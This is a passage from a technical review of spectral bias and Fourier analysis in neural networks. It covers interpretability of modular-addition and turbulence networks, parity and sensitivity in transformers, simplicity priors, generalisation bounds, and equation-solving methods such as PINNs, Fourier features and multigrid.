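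This is a serious objection to explanations that rest on a spectrum alone. Fu and colleagues mention Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred structure from spectra, but the objection has less force in that case because Nanda and colleagues also removed the waves and measured the effect.

Fu and colleagues also trained networks on addition alone and found that the base in which numbers are written determines which periods appear. Training in base 10 gave clean results for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and training in base 15 did so for remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers did no better than chance.

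### Filters in a turbulence network

Fourier analysis has also helped explain networks used in simulations of turbulent flow, which are important for modelling weather and climate. A coarse simulation cannot represent small eddies, so researchers train a network to estimate their effect on the larger flow. A network trained on one flow usually fails on a very different one. Researchers can often repair it by retraining a single layer on a little data from the new flow, but they have to decide which layer. Subel, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling*, used Fourier analysis to explain which layer is best to retrain.

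Their network had 11 convolutional layers, with 4,096 kernels in each hidden layer. A kernel here is a five-by-five grid of weights that slides across the flow field, not the neural tangent kernel. A researcher learns almost nothing from looking at the 25 weights, but much more from their Fourier transform. This is because sliding a fixed kernel across a wave only makes the wave stronger or weaker and perhaps shifts it, and the transform shows these changes for each wave. In one dimension, for example, a kernel that averages five neighbouring points acts as a low-pass filter. It multiplies a wave 50 points long by 0.98 and completely removes a wave five points long.

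Subel and colleagues grouped the kernels by their spectra and found low-pass filters, high-pass filters (which keep only fine detail), band-pass filters (which keep a range of intermediate sizes), and Gabor filters (which respond to stripes of a particular width and direction). All of these act on spatial frequencies in the flow field, the counterpart of frequencies in an image.

They then studied three pairs of flows. In one pair, the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly turbulent a flow is, rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Retraining the second layer alone closed most or all of the gap in each pair, with a tenth as many examples as the original training. The usual advice is to retrain the layers nearest the output, but in the first pair, retraining the tenth layer was as bad as no retraining.

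The spectra explain the difference. The new flows required different predictions at large scales. When Subel and colleagues retrained the second layer, a few nearly inactive kernels became clear low-pass filters, which changed the large-scale part of the signal. Retraining the tenth layer produced irregular filters that mostly affected fine detail. This explanation of a particular network helps researchers decide which layer to retrain, and they can check it against the known physics of the flow.

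The analysis covers only part of the network. Subel and colleagues say that everything the original network learned is still difficult to understand, because it has so many kernels and the ReLU after each layer mixes the waves. They also expect some of their findings to be specific to these flows and this design. They add that the second layer converged faster, so its learning large scales is consistent with spectral bias. That is at most an analogy, because spectral bias concerns response frequency, not the scales of a flow.

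In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on a simplified two-layer ocean. They found the same types of filter, both in flows dominated by round eddies and in flows with long jets. When the network was given an unfamiliar flow, its internal signals were too weak at some scales, and retraining one layer corrected this. But they write that it is still unclear why particular filters, or combinations of them, work well.

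### Why waves suit these tasks

In both addition modulo 113 and turbulence in a uniform simulated flow, shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Adding 1 to a number moves it one position around a circle of 113, and the correct answer also moves one position. Moving an eddy ten kilometres east moves its effect ten kilometres east. Sines and cosines suit such problems because a shift changes a wave's position in its cycle but not its frequency. The Fourier transform therefore separates a complicated operation into simple ones that researchers can examine one at a time. Physicists also already describe turbulence by the strength of eddies of each size, so they know what a useful filter should do.

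Networks trained on other tasks are harder to analyze. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other calculations with remainders have no known formula to look for inside the network. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studies how networks learn to combine operations such as reorderings of a list, calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Swapping the order of two reorderings can change the result, so the analysis must represent each one with matrices instead of a single angle.

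Subel and colleagues expect to need other basis functions, such as wavelets, even for flows that differ from place to place. A network that detects tumours in scans is even harder to explain this way. Researchers can calculate the spectra of the filters in its early convolutional layers and describe which details those layers pass on. But the difference between a tumour and a harmless shadow is not a shift, a rotation or a known law of physics, so Fourier analysis gives researchers no formula to look for in the layers that use those details to tell the two apart.

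## Whether a low-frequency preference explains generalisation

The random-label experiment showed that neither a network's size nor its training method explains why it does well on new data. Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that networks generalise because they favour low frequencies, and most real targets, unlike random labels, consist mainly of low frequencies.

### The argument in four steps

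| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Many functions fit the training data | The random-label experiment |
| Training favours the low-frequency ones | Theorems for very wide two-layer networks, looser theorems for others, and measurements on curves and along some directions in image data |
| Real targets are mostly low-frequency | Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR10 along a few directions; otherwise an assumption |
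| So the network does well on new data | An upper limit on the error of very wide two-layer networks; otherwise an inference |

A thousand new pictures, each belonging to one of ten classes, can be labelled in 10^1000 ways. A network that can memorise random labels could produce almost any of these labellings while still fitting its training data, and nearly all of them would be badly wrong.

The second step contains two claims: training fits low frequencies first (spectral bias), and the finished network oscillates little between its training points. Only the second claim directly concerns new data, because a network trained to a perfect fit has also learned the high-frequency parts of the training labels. In very wide two-layer networks, how fast the network learns each frequency controls both the order of learning and the shape of the final function. In ordinary networks, the order and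 the final shape are less closely linked. For example, a network with large initial weights can fit its training points and still keep the high frequencies it started with.

The third step is an empirical claim that researchers have to check for each task. In hundreds of dimensions, a preference for low frequencies alone leaves most of the function undetermined, so the labels must also depend mainly on the directions in which the data vary most.

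### Parity and false low frequencies

Xu and colleagues compared the two image collections with a task on which networks fail. The task was to compute the parity of ten inputs, each +1 or −1. Parity is 1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The researchers trained a tanh network with hidden layers of 500 and 100 neurons on 200 of the 1,024 possible combinations, chosen at random. The network fitted those 200 very well but did badly on the rest.

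The Fourier transform of this function has size

|sin 2πk₁| × |sin 2πk₂| × … × |sin 2πk₁₀|.

Each factor reaches its maximum of 1 at kⱼ = ¼, the highest frequency distinguishable from samples at +1 and −1. If all ten kⱼ are equal, the size of the transform falls from 1 at kⱼ = ¼ to about 0.00007 at kⱼ = 1/16, so parity has almost no low-frequency part.

The transform looks different when computed from only the 200 training points. At frequency zero, it equals the average label. This average is exactly zero over all 1,024 inputs, but a random sample rarely contains equal numbers of both labels, so its average is typically about 0.06 above or below zero. Errors of similar size appear at other low frequencies. This effect is called aliasing. On a limited set of points, a fast function partly coincides with slow ones, just as waves with 1 and 11 cycles per unit coincide at points 0.1 apart.

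These false low frequencies are enough to fit the training data. The ten inputs have 386 products of at most four inputs, counting the constant, and some combination of these will almost always match any labels on 200 random points. On the other 824 points, that combination does worse than guessing, because its outputs lean slightly towards the wrong answer. Parity has zero correlation with every product of fewer inputs, so the combination's output times the correct answer must add up to zero over all 1,024 inputs. If the combination matches all the training labels, this sum is 200 on the training points, so it must be −200 on the rest.

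Xu and colleagues found much the same problem in a real network, which is not restricted to such products. The transform of the trained network's output differed from that of parity at almost all frequencies. The network failed because it favoured the wrong functions, even though the training data contained enough information to do better. An algorithm restricted to products of the inputs could identify the right one from about a dozen examples by solving linear equations modulo 2.

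On MNIST and CIFAR10, the transforms of the training labels and of the network's output both closely matched the transform of all the labels at the dominant low frequencies. High frequencies were so weak that aliasing hardly mattered. The argument predicts this, but the comparison is coarse, because the CIFAR10 network's spectrum along the chosen direction looked right even though the network got 28 per cent of the test pictures wrong. Parity also differs from image classification in more than frequency, since in parity every input matters and none repeats information from another.

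### Early stopping

Noisy data provide another test. In their 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues took a staircase version of sin(x) with steps of 0.5 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They trained a tanh network with four hidden layers on 300 evenly spaced points between −10 and 10, then tested it on 6,000 points in the same range. The training error became very small, while the test error fell at first and then rose.

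When the test error was lowest, the network's output was a smooth curve that captured the main low-frequency peak of the target. The spectra of the training and test data agreed only around that peak, because noise dominated the training data at higher frequencies. With further training, the network began to fit the noise.

Early stopping works here because noise and signal have different spectra. Independent noise has about the same strength at all of the roughly 150 frequencies that 300 points can distinguish, while most of the signal is in the lowest few. A network that has fitted only the ten lowest frequencies has learned most of the signal and about a fifteenth of the noise. It has also missed the sharp edges of the staircase, which are part of the signal but depend on high frequencies.

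This convincingly explains early stopping when the target varies slowly and the data are evenly spread. But it explains little of the original puzzle, because most of the networks in the random-label experiment reached 100 per cent accuracy on the true training labels without stopping early, and still classified new pictures far better than chance.

### A limit on the error

For very wide two-layer networks, theorists can turn the whole argument into a theorem. It uses the penalty on high frequencies that such a network minimises. For a network whose initial output is zero, write E(h) for the penalty of a function h. In the form that Xu and colleagues give in their overview, the theorem limits the mean squared error on new data to

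(C/√n) · E(f) · (2 + 4√(2 log(4/δ))),

where f is the target, n is the number of examples and C depends only on how fast the network learns each frequency. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of examples.

The proof starts from the fact that the target fits the training data. Training ends at the function with the lowest penalty among those that fit, so the network's penalty cannot exceed the target's penalty, E(f). Functions with a limited penalty are poor at matching coin flips, and their Rademacher complexity falls as 1/√n. Classical learning theory then gives the limit on the error. That theory failed for ordinary networks because they can match coin flips almost perfectly, but it works here because it is applied only to the functions that training can reach for a given target. The limit does not depend on the number of neurons, and four times as many examples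 halve it. Any function that fits random labels has a very large penalty, so in that case the limit is too large to be useful.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published an early version of the theorem along with the linear frequency principle model. To test the theorem's main prediction, they trained networks of 5,000 ReLU neurons on 20 samples of a sine wave and measured the error at 500 other points. As the wave's frequency rose from 1 to 4 cycles, both the penalty and the test error increased. Twenty evenly spaced points are enough to identify all of these waves, so the increase does not come from having too few samples.

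The limit gives the right trend but is too loose to be useful here. If the target reaches a height of 1, the limit in the 2019 version is at least 3.1 for 20 examples at 95 per cent confidence. The actual errors were a few thousandths at most, and even a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 0.5 on a sine wave. The theorem becomes extremely demanding with more inputs, because for d inputs the penalty grows at least as fast as ‖ξ‖^(d+1) at high frequencies. With the 784 inputs of MNIST, doubling a frequency multiplies its contribution by about 2^785.

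The theorem also assumes noiseless labels and a network in the lazy regime. Luo and colleagues, who made it more rigorous in 2020, describe it as a qualitative explanation of when networks succeed and fail, which seems right.

### Text and other discrete inputs

Frequency is hard to apply to text, because nothing lies halfway between two words. The number of inputs that interact can replace it, because for functions of inputs that are +1 or −1, a high frequency means that many inputs interact. The parity function, which multiplies such inputs together, shows this. At these two values, an input xⱼ equals sin(πxⱼ/2), a wave at the top frequency of ¼. A product of three inputs therefore oscillates at the top frequency in three directions and does not oscillate in the others.

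Every function of n such inputs is a sum of products, each with its own coefficient. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The average sensitivity is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of inputs in its product. For this vote it is ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¾ = 1.5. If the outputs are +1 and −1, it is also the number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped on its own, averaged over all combinations of input values. With n inputs, the average sensitivity is 1 for a function that copies its first input, grows as √n for majority, and reaches the maximum, n, for parity.

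Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, used this measure to explain why transformers have great difficulty learning parity, and why the solutions they learn on short inputs fail on longer ones. Transformers can represent parity, and other researchers had already constructed one by hand that does. Recurrent networks learn parity easily and handle longer inputs correctly.

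The difficulty comes from averaging. An attention head computes a weighted average over all positions, so flipping one of 1,000 inputs typically changes the result by about a thousandth. For parity, this change has to reverse the output. Layer normalisation can magnify the change because it divides a list of internal values by their standard deviation, which may be very small. But then a slight change to the weights can greatly alter the magnification, and with it the output.

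Hahn and Rofin prove that this fragility is unavoidable in transformers that are much wider than they are deep. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, average sensitivity s and input length n, even a tiny random change to the weights alters the outputs by a mean square of at least about s/n when n is large enough. For parity this is 1, the same change as replacing every output with zero. For majority, s/n shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer, so the theorem sets no useful minimum.

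Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30 and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the outputs. For parity, the effect grew steadily with length. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. They also trained transformers on random functions of ten bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The trained networks filled in the missing values so that the resulting functions were less sensitive than the true ones, and the difference was largest when they had the least data.

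A network can avoid this problem by writing down intermediate results. To compute parity, it can keep a running product and multiply it by one new input at a time. Each step depends on only two values, so the sensitivity of each step stays low however long the input is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer this way, small changes to its weights had little effect even at input lengths of around 300.

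Hahn and Rofin describe the preference for low sensitivity as an analogue of spectral bias. The analogy fits the claim about which function the network ends up with well, but not the claim about the order of learning, because the theorem does not cover the course of training. The theorem also applies only to very long inputs and to transformers that read their whole input at once and produce a single value. They point out that low sensitivity helps on real data only if the real task has low sensitivity too. Changing one word of a film review seldom reverses its verdict, but inserting "not" can. The contrast with recurrent networks shows that difficulty with parity depends on the architecture.

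### Preferences that exist before training

In the spectral bias explanation, the preference for smooth functions comes from training. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the same preference in untrained networks. They assigned random weights to networks with two inputs, calculated the output at every point of a grid, and took the Fourier transform. They measured complexity by the average frequency, weighted by amplitude, which is 3 for sin(x) + sin(5x). They also measured the degree of the polynomials needed to describe the function and how well its list of outputs could be compressed. The three kinds of measure closely agreed.

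Almost all the random ReLU networks computed low-frequency functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity increased greatly with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size, and shortcut connections kept complexity low at any depth. Width did not affect complexity, which fits the observation that adding neurons need not cause overfitting.

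Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, by fixing a set of waves and giving them random amplitudes. Its output before training looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it practically useless. In ordinary architectures, the complexity of a network's function before training correlated strongly with its complexity afterwards, and designs biased towards complex functions did better on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic. They conclude that a network's preferred complexity should match the task, and that even a good match is hardly sufficient for generalisation. This account would also explain the oscillating output of the network with narrow Ricker activations.

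Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Each function is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer tanh network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity K by how well its list of answers compressed. The probability of drawing a function fell roughly as 2^−K.

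The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K. This growth cancels the network's preference for simple functions, so the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one. Picking functions at random would almost always give a complex one. Raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakened the preference. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

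Both versions of the network could fit 64 training inputs perfectly. On the other 64, the version with small weights did much better when the target was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. Mingard and colleagues also predicted how complex the trained networks would be. They multiplied the probability of a function before training by (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs makes no mistake on m training examples. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, for example, has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting all 64 examples. The predictions closely matched the results of gradient descent for three targets of different complexity.

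This seriously challenges explanations based on the order of learning. If gradient descent finds roughly the same functions as drawing random weights until a set fits the data, then the order in which it learns frequencies may be a side effect. Teney and colleagues also cite a study in which training methods that use no gradients generalised as often as gradient descent.

Frequency, or sensitivity, is still useful alongside simplicity because it helps to identify which simple functions a network is unlikely to find. Parity, for example, has one of the shortest possible descriptions, "multiply all the inputs", yet networks generalise badly on it. This is consistent with the rule that Mingard and colleagues use. Because 2^−K is only an upper limit, complex functions must be rare, but some simple ones may be rare too. The experiment with larger weights cannot separate the two explanations, since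 large weights make a tanh network's function both more complex and higher in frequency.

Mingard and colleagues found similar trends on MNIST and CIFAR10, where larger initial weights and more layers increased the error of tanh networks. But these tasks were too large for the full calculation, so the evidence is only that the trends are qualitatively similar.

A preference for simple functions can also do harm. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to difficult problems often depend on superficial features that are reliable only in the training setting. A network might recognise cows by the green grass behind them and do well on new pictures from the same collection, then fail on a cow on a beach. All the explanations of generalisation above assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, so by their standard this network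 generalises well.

### Predicting accuracy in advance

The frequency argument would be circular if the only evidence that a target has low frequencies were that networks learn it well. Researchers can calculate parity's spectrum from a formula and, for images, the labels' transform along a chosen direction, both without training a network. In 2018 Xu and colleagues also made the testable prediction that a network should generalise badly if the target has a strong peak at a frequency too high for the training points to identify.

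The error limit for wide networks is less useful as a prediction, because it depends on the spectrum of the whole target. Anyone who knew that would not need the network. The overview by Xu and colleagues cites a related limit, by Arora and colleagues, which requires only the training labels Y and the neural tangent kernel K:

√(2YᵀK⁻¹Y / n).

The quantity YᵀK⁻¹Y splits the labels into the eigenfunctions of the kernel and divides each squared amount by its eigenvalue. In the earlier example of two training points, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, the limit is about 1.03 if both labels are 1 and about 4.47 if they are 1 and −1. So this calculation can distinguish smooth labels from jagged ones before training begins, which is what Zhang, Bengio and colleagues required of any measure after their random-label experiment.

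Karkada and colleagues go further by predicting learning curves from the statistics of images. These curves give the size of the error as well as an upper limit. However, both calculations are for kernel methods. Mingard and colleagues add that such theories show how a kernel must match its task to generalise, but not why the match so often exists.

The argument explains much less about which of two networks will do better. On the true CIFAR10 labels, the small Inception network scored 35 points higher on new pictures than the plain network with one hidden layer, although both had fitted the training pictures perfectly and had the same target spectrum. A general preference for low frequencies cannot account for this gap if both networks have it. A stronger preference doesn't always help either, since the more accurate networks that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared on CIFAR10 had higher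 frequencies between classes and lower ones within them. Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why such flexible models generalise at all from the question of how to make a model that already generalises do better. Frequency partly answers the first question. A theory that answers the second would have to describe how convolutional layers and learned features change which low-frequency functions a network favours.

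## What the theory has predicted and helped to build

In their overview, Xu and colleagues propose judging the study of frequency by a practical test, which is whether it shows people what a method can and cannot do, as chemistry does. Spectral bias implies that a network will be slow to learn a target with important high frequencies and will fill gaps in its data smoothly. Scientific computing is a good place to check both claims because engineers often know roughly which frequencies a solution contains and have older methods to compare with.

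### Poisson's equation and the Jacobi method

In 2019, Xu and colleagues used a network with hidden layers of 4,000, 500 and 400 neurons to solve the Poisson equation for a string held at zero at x = −1 and x = 1. The load along the string was g(x) = sin(x) + 4 sin(4x) − 8 sin(8x) + 16 sin(24x), so the solution contains sin(x), sin(4x)/4, −sin(8x)/8 and sin(24x)/36, plus a straight line that makes both ends zero. The loss was the energy of the loaded string, the sum of ½h′(x)² − g(x)h(x) over the grid points, plus a penalty for nonzero values at the ends. The true solution has the lowest energy, so they could train the network without giving it that solution. The relative error fell first at the low frequencies, as spectral bias predicts.

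The Jacobi method, a much older way to solve such equations, has the opposite preference. It divides the interval into n equal parts and repeatedly replaces the value at each grid point with the average of its two neighbours, plus a fixed amount that depends on the load. This step leaves the true solution unchanged, so the error at each point simply becomes the average of the errors on either side. If the error at point i is sin(ikπ/n), a wave with k half-cycles, the average is

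½ sin((i − 1)kπ/n) + ½ sin((i + 1)kπ/n) = cos(kπ/n) · sin(ikπ/n).

Each step multiplies the wave by cos(kπ/n). The table shows what this means for n = 100.

| Half-cycles k | Factor per step | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9995 | 1,404 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.951 | 14 |
| 30 | 0.588 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 0 | gone after one step |
| 99 | −0.9995 | 1,404 |

Averaging flattens a ripple at once but hardly changes a broad hump. The error shrinks faster at higher frequencies only up to k = 50, because the highest-frequency waves change sign at every step and barely shrink. Moving only two thirds of the way to the average fixes this. On a finer grid, low-frequency waves shrink much more slowly. With n = 1,000, halving the error at k = 1 takes about 140,000 steps.

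Xu and colleagues therefore ran the network first and passed its output to the Jacobi method. The network quickly removed the slow errors, and the Jacobi method then removed the fast ones. Switching too early leaves slow errors for the Jacobi method to remove, while switching too late wastes time using the network on fast ones. Xu and colleagues could judge when to switch by comparing each output with the known solution, which an engineer with a new problem would not have.

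The Jacobi method is also a weak baseline, because a computer can solve this one-dimensional grid problem directly in a number of operations proportional to n. For harder problems, there is the multigrid method. In *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025) treat it as the standard that networks have yet to reach. Multigrid moves the errors that shrink slowly to coarser grids, where the same wave spans fewer points. At k = 1, for example, halving the error takes 1,404 Jacobi steps on a grid of 100 intervals but two on a grid of four. By moving between grids, the method reduces errors at all frequencies equally fast. Xu, Zhang and Cai see promise for networks in problems with many dimensions or complicated shapes, where grids require too much computation. The 2019 experiment confirms a prediction about the order of learning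 but does not provide a better way to solve Poisson's equation.

### Losses that contain derivatives

Networks that solve equations usually have derivatives in their loss, and this can weaken or even reverse spectral bias. The derivative of sin(kx) is k cos(kx), so a loss that squares the error in the slope weights a wave of frequency k by k². Xu and colleagues added such a term to the usual loss for their standard target, sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x). The three waves then had weights of 2, 10 and 26 instead of 1 each, and the high frequencies converged much faster.

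*Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared three losses on a Poisson equation whose solution is cos(πx) + ½ cos(6πx) + ½ cos(36πx), using the same network, initial weights and 5,000 training points for each. The regression loss compares the output with the known solution. The Deep Ritz loss is an energy like the one in the 2019 experiment. The physics-informed neural network (PINN) loss squares the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation, so it contains second derivatives.

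| Loss | Weight of wave k | Weight of k = 36 relative to k = 1 | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1 | 1 | 1 and 6 before 36 |
| Deep Ritz | k² | 1,296 | 36 about as fast as the others |
| PINN | k⁴ | 1.7 million | 36 first, with a large error left at 1 |

Xu and colleagues describe this as a competition, in a derivation they call very non-rigorous. The learning rate of a wave is roughly the kernel's eigenvalue for that wave multiplied by its weight in the loss. If the eigenvalues fall with frequency k as 1/k³, a weight of k² makes the rate fall as 1/k, so low frequencies are still learned first, while a weight of k⁴ makes the rate grow in proportion to k, so high frequencies are learned first. For wide tanh networks, whose rates fall exponentially, no power of k can compensate at very high frequencies.

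The 2019 network learned low frequencies first with an energy loss, but in the later test an energy loss removed that order. The two results are compatible because Feng and colleagues gave their network ready-made waves as inputs, which weakens its preference for low frequencies. But an account based on competing effects can fit either outcome afterwards, and it predicts the order only if somebody works out both effects beforehand. The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues says that equation-solving networks generally still learn low frequencies first, that high-order derivatives can make training unstable, and that nobody has compared the different losses systematically.

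With a PINN loss, then, low frequencies may be the harder ones to learn. Feng and colleagues therefore added the output of a small tanh network, which learns low frequencies first because of its ordinary spectral bias, to that of the main network. On a solution with frequencies from 0.1π to 100π, the combination had an error of 2.7 per cent with the best method of weighting the two outputs, lower than the main network's error on its own.

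### Helping networks learn fast waves

Most remedies for slow learning present a fast wave to the network as a slow one. Fourier features, which Tancik and colleagues introduced in 2020 for reconstructing images, replace the input x with many waves cos(2πb·x) and sin(2πb·x), for chosen frequencies b. For example, sin(16πx) completes eight cycles between 0 and 1, but if b = 8 is one of the chosen frequencies, the network receives this wave as an input and only has to copy it. Neural radiance fields, which reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs and draw it from new angles, use such inputs. Somebody still has to choose the frequencies. If they are too low, the network remains slow to learn fine detail, and if they are too high, its output may oscillate between the data points.

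Multi-scale networks stretch the input instead. They add up parts such as f₁(x), f₂(2x), f₃(4x) and f₄(8x). For the part that receives z = 8x, sin(40x) becomes the lower-frequency sin(5z). The stretching applies to all directions at once, so a problem with more inputs does not need more scales. Xu and colleagues also review an alternative that divides the target into frequency bands and shifts each band down to low frequencies, but with ten bands per input, ten inputs would mean ten billion combinations.

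Another approach trains a second network on the first one's error. If the target is sin(x) + 0.01 sin(40x) and the first network has learned only the slow wave, the error is 0.01 sin(40x). An ordinary second network would have the same bias, so its target must be multiplied by 100 and its input by 40, which turns the error into a plain sine wave. The Fourier transform of the error gives both numbers.

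Feng and colleagues added cross-attention to a network with Fourier features. Cross-attention computes a weighted average of groups of features, with weights that depend on the input, so the network can rely on fast waves in one part of a picture and slow ones in another. They compared this network with one that had the same Fourier features but no attention.

| Task | Error without attention | Error with attention |
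|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard pattern | 0.0028 | 0.00044 |
| Two wave patterns with a curved border | 0.0104 | 0.0045 |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation, slower solution | 0.0070 | 0.0038 |
| The same equation, faster solution | 0.072 | 0.034 |
| Three-dimensional equation from molecular physics | 0.610 | 0.139 |

On four photographs, which the networks learned as functions of pixel position, attention reduced the error by 21 to 35 per cent. Some of these gains may come from the extra weights in the attention layers. Fourier features, the older remedy, contribute more than attention where the problem is hardest. On the faster Poisson problem, a network without them had an error of 7.03, where an output of zero everywhere would give an error of 1. Adding Fourier features reduced the error almost a hundredfold, and attention then halved it.

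Feng and colleagues also used the Fourier transform to find which features a network lacked. They partly trained a network on a sum of three waves with frequencies 2, 20 and 40, computed the spectrum of its output, and added the strongest frequencies to its inputs. After the same total amount of training, this network's error was 0.011, compared with 0.188 for one that kept its original inputs. The target had only three frequencies, all of which already showed up in the partly trained network's output, so a target with a broad spectrum would be a harder test.

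Preconditioned training changes the learning rates and leaves the inputs unchanged. Jiang and colleagues show that, in the lazy regime, the Levenberg–Marquardt method changes the rate for each error pattern from its eigenvalue λ to λ/(λ + μ), where the user chooses μ. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001, gradient descent learns one pattern 1,000 times faster than the other. With μ = 0.001, the Levenberg–Marquardt rates are 0.999 and 0.5. The Gauss–Newton method, which corresponds to μ = 0, gives every pattern the same rate, except those with eigenvalues so small that the calculation has to leave them out. These patterns typically have the highest frequencies.

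Jiang and colleagues tested this on a sum of three sine waves, using a network with 80 hidden neurons. Under Gauss–Newton training, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at nearly the same rate, as the formula predicts. The advantage ended when the network left the lazy regime. Each step also takes a lot of computation, because it involves solving a large system of equations. They had already seen the method reduce final accuracy on MNIST, and the loss was severe in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, which reached 45 per cent accuracy on unseen examples, compared with 100 per cent with Adam.

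### Letting the bias fill the gaps

Spectral bias is sometimes what the user wants. Xu and colleagues describe a test on a two-dimensional Poisson equation in which the load was given at only 25 points. Two-layer networks with many neurons gave smooth solutions, while a conventional method, which adds up fixed basis functions, produced sharp spikes when it had many more functions than points. They prove that as the number of basis functions grows, the conventional method's solution approaches that of a different problem, in which the whole load is concentrated at the 25 points. They acknowledge that the comparison is artificial, because nobody would normally use so many basis functions. Spectral bias can also do harm, and they suggest that it explains why a network in another study smoothed out a shock wave.

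Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, rely on the bias to choose among infinitely many answers. They study conformal field theories, which describe systems that look the same at every scale, such as a magnet at the exact temperature where it loses its magnetism. A correlator describes how measurements at different points are related. For four points on a line, it reduces to a function G(z) between z = 0 and z = 1 that satisfies

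G(z) = (z/(1 − z))^(2Δ) · G(1 − z),

where the number Δ describes how the measured quantity changes with scale. This condition, called crossing symmetry, is far too weak to determine G. Given one solution, adding b(z)/(1 − z)^(2Δ) gives another for any function b with b(z) = b(1 − z).

Ghosh and colleagues trained small networks to satisfy the condition. The only other information they gave the networks was G's behaviour near z = 0 and its value at one point, usually between 0.3 and 0.4. Infinitely many solutions fit these constraints, but the networks, which had two or three hidden layers and trained in minutes on a laptop, matched known correlators to within a few per cent across a wide range of theories. For the three-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of magnetism with no known exact formula, the researchers compared the results with independent numerical calculations.

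Further findings support the explanation that the networks pick out an unusually smooth solution. ReLU networks, whose functions have corners, gave worse results than networks with smooth activation functions. A polynomial fit also worked when it penalised the fast-varying terms, but it is unclear how to choose the strength of the penalty without knowing the answer. By three measures of smoothness, the true correlators were among the smoothest functions that meet the conditions.

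This is an impressive use of the theory, but spectral bias explains only why the networks choose a smooth function. It doesn't explain why correlators in nature are so smooth, which is a question for physics that Ghosh and colleagues leave open. The method also needs the correlator's value at one point, which has to come from another source when the correlator is unknown.

### An error that frequency did not explain

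Deep operator networks also turn one function into another, such as a wave's shape now into its shape a moment later. One part of the network, the trunk, produces a set of basic shapes. The other, the branch, calculates how much of each shape to add. In *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, Heinlein and Taraz (2026) found that with enough shapes, most of the error comes from the branch. To study the branch, they replaced the trunk with fixed shapes calculated from the training solutions. The amount of each shape is then a function of the starting condition, and the frequency of that function is a response frequency.

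They first built artificial data in which they controlled these frequencies. When all the shapes were about equally important to the loss, the network learned the low-frequency amounts better. When the first shape was about 55 times as important as the fifth, the network eventually learned the important amounts even if their frequencies were high.

They then turned to three real equations. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, the errors were larger for the amounts with higher estimated frequencies, which fits spectral bias. For the advection–diffusion equation, which describes how something like smoke drifts and spreads, the estimated frequencies hardly differed between shapes. The network overfitted all the shapes about equally, and more than for the other equations.

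Spectral bias could not explain the difference, because the three problems have different numbers of inputs and Heinlein and Taraz had no reliable way to compare frequencies between them. Even within one problem, they had to estimate frequency from how much an amount changes between neighbouring examples, and they trusted the estimates only as a guide to the trend. Their alternative explanation, which does not involve frequency, is that the solutions of the advection–diffusion equation may have been easier to memorise because they are combinations of exactly 20 shapes, the same number as the network had. They have not tested this.

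The theory made no prediction in this case, because nobody could measure the quantity a prediction would depend on. Even where researchers can measure it, a large relative error in fine detail may have another cause, as shown by the flat errors that Ainslie and colleagues found in November 2026.

### Image and language models

The successful remedies mostly apply to functions of two or three coordinates. A network that classifies photographs has hundreds or thousands of inputs, and a list of Fourier features could cover only a tiny part of the possible frequencies.

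Xu and colleagues cite uses in ordinary image models. Some researchers improve the fine detail in generated pictures by adding a loss term that compares the frequencies of generated and real pictures, but these are image frequencies. Others save computation early in training, while the network is learning the slowly varying, robust part of its target, by calculating with fewer digits or looking for a small part of the network that can replace the whole. But these savings would also be possible if networks learned the strongest patterns first for some reason other than frequency.

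The closest result for language models is Hahn and Rofin's, which relates a transformer's difficulty with parity to the function's sensitivity and explains why writing down intermediate results helps. The original transformer of 2017 represented each word's position by sines and cosines of many frequencies, much like Fourier features, but it was not an application of the theory because it came a year before the first papers on spectral bias.

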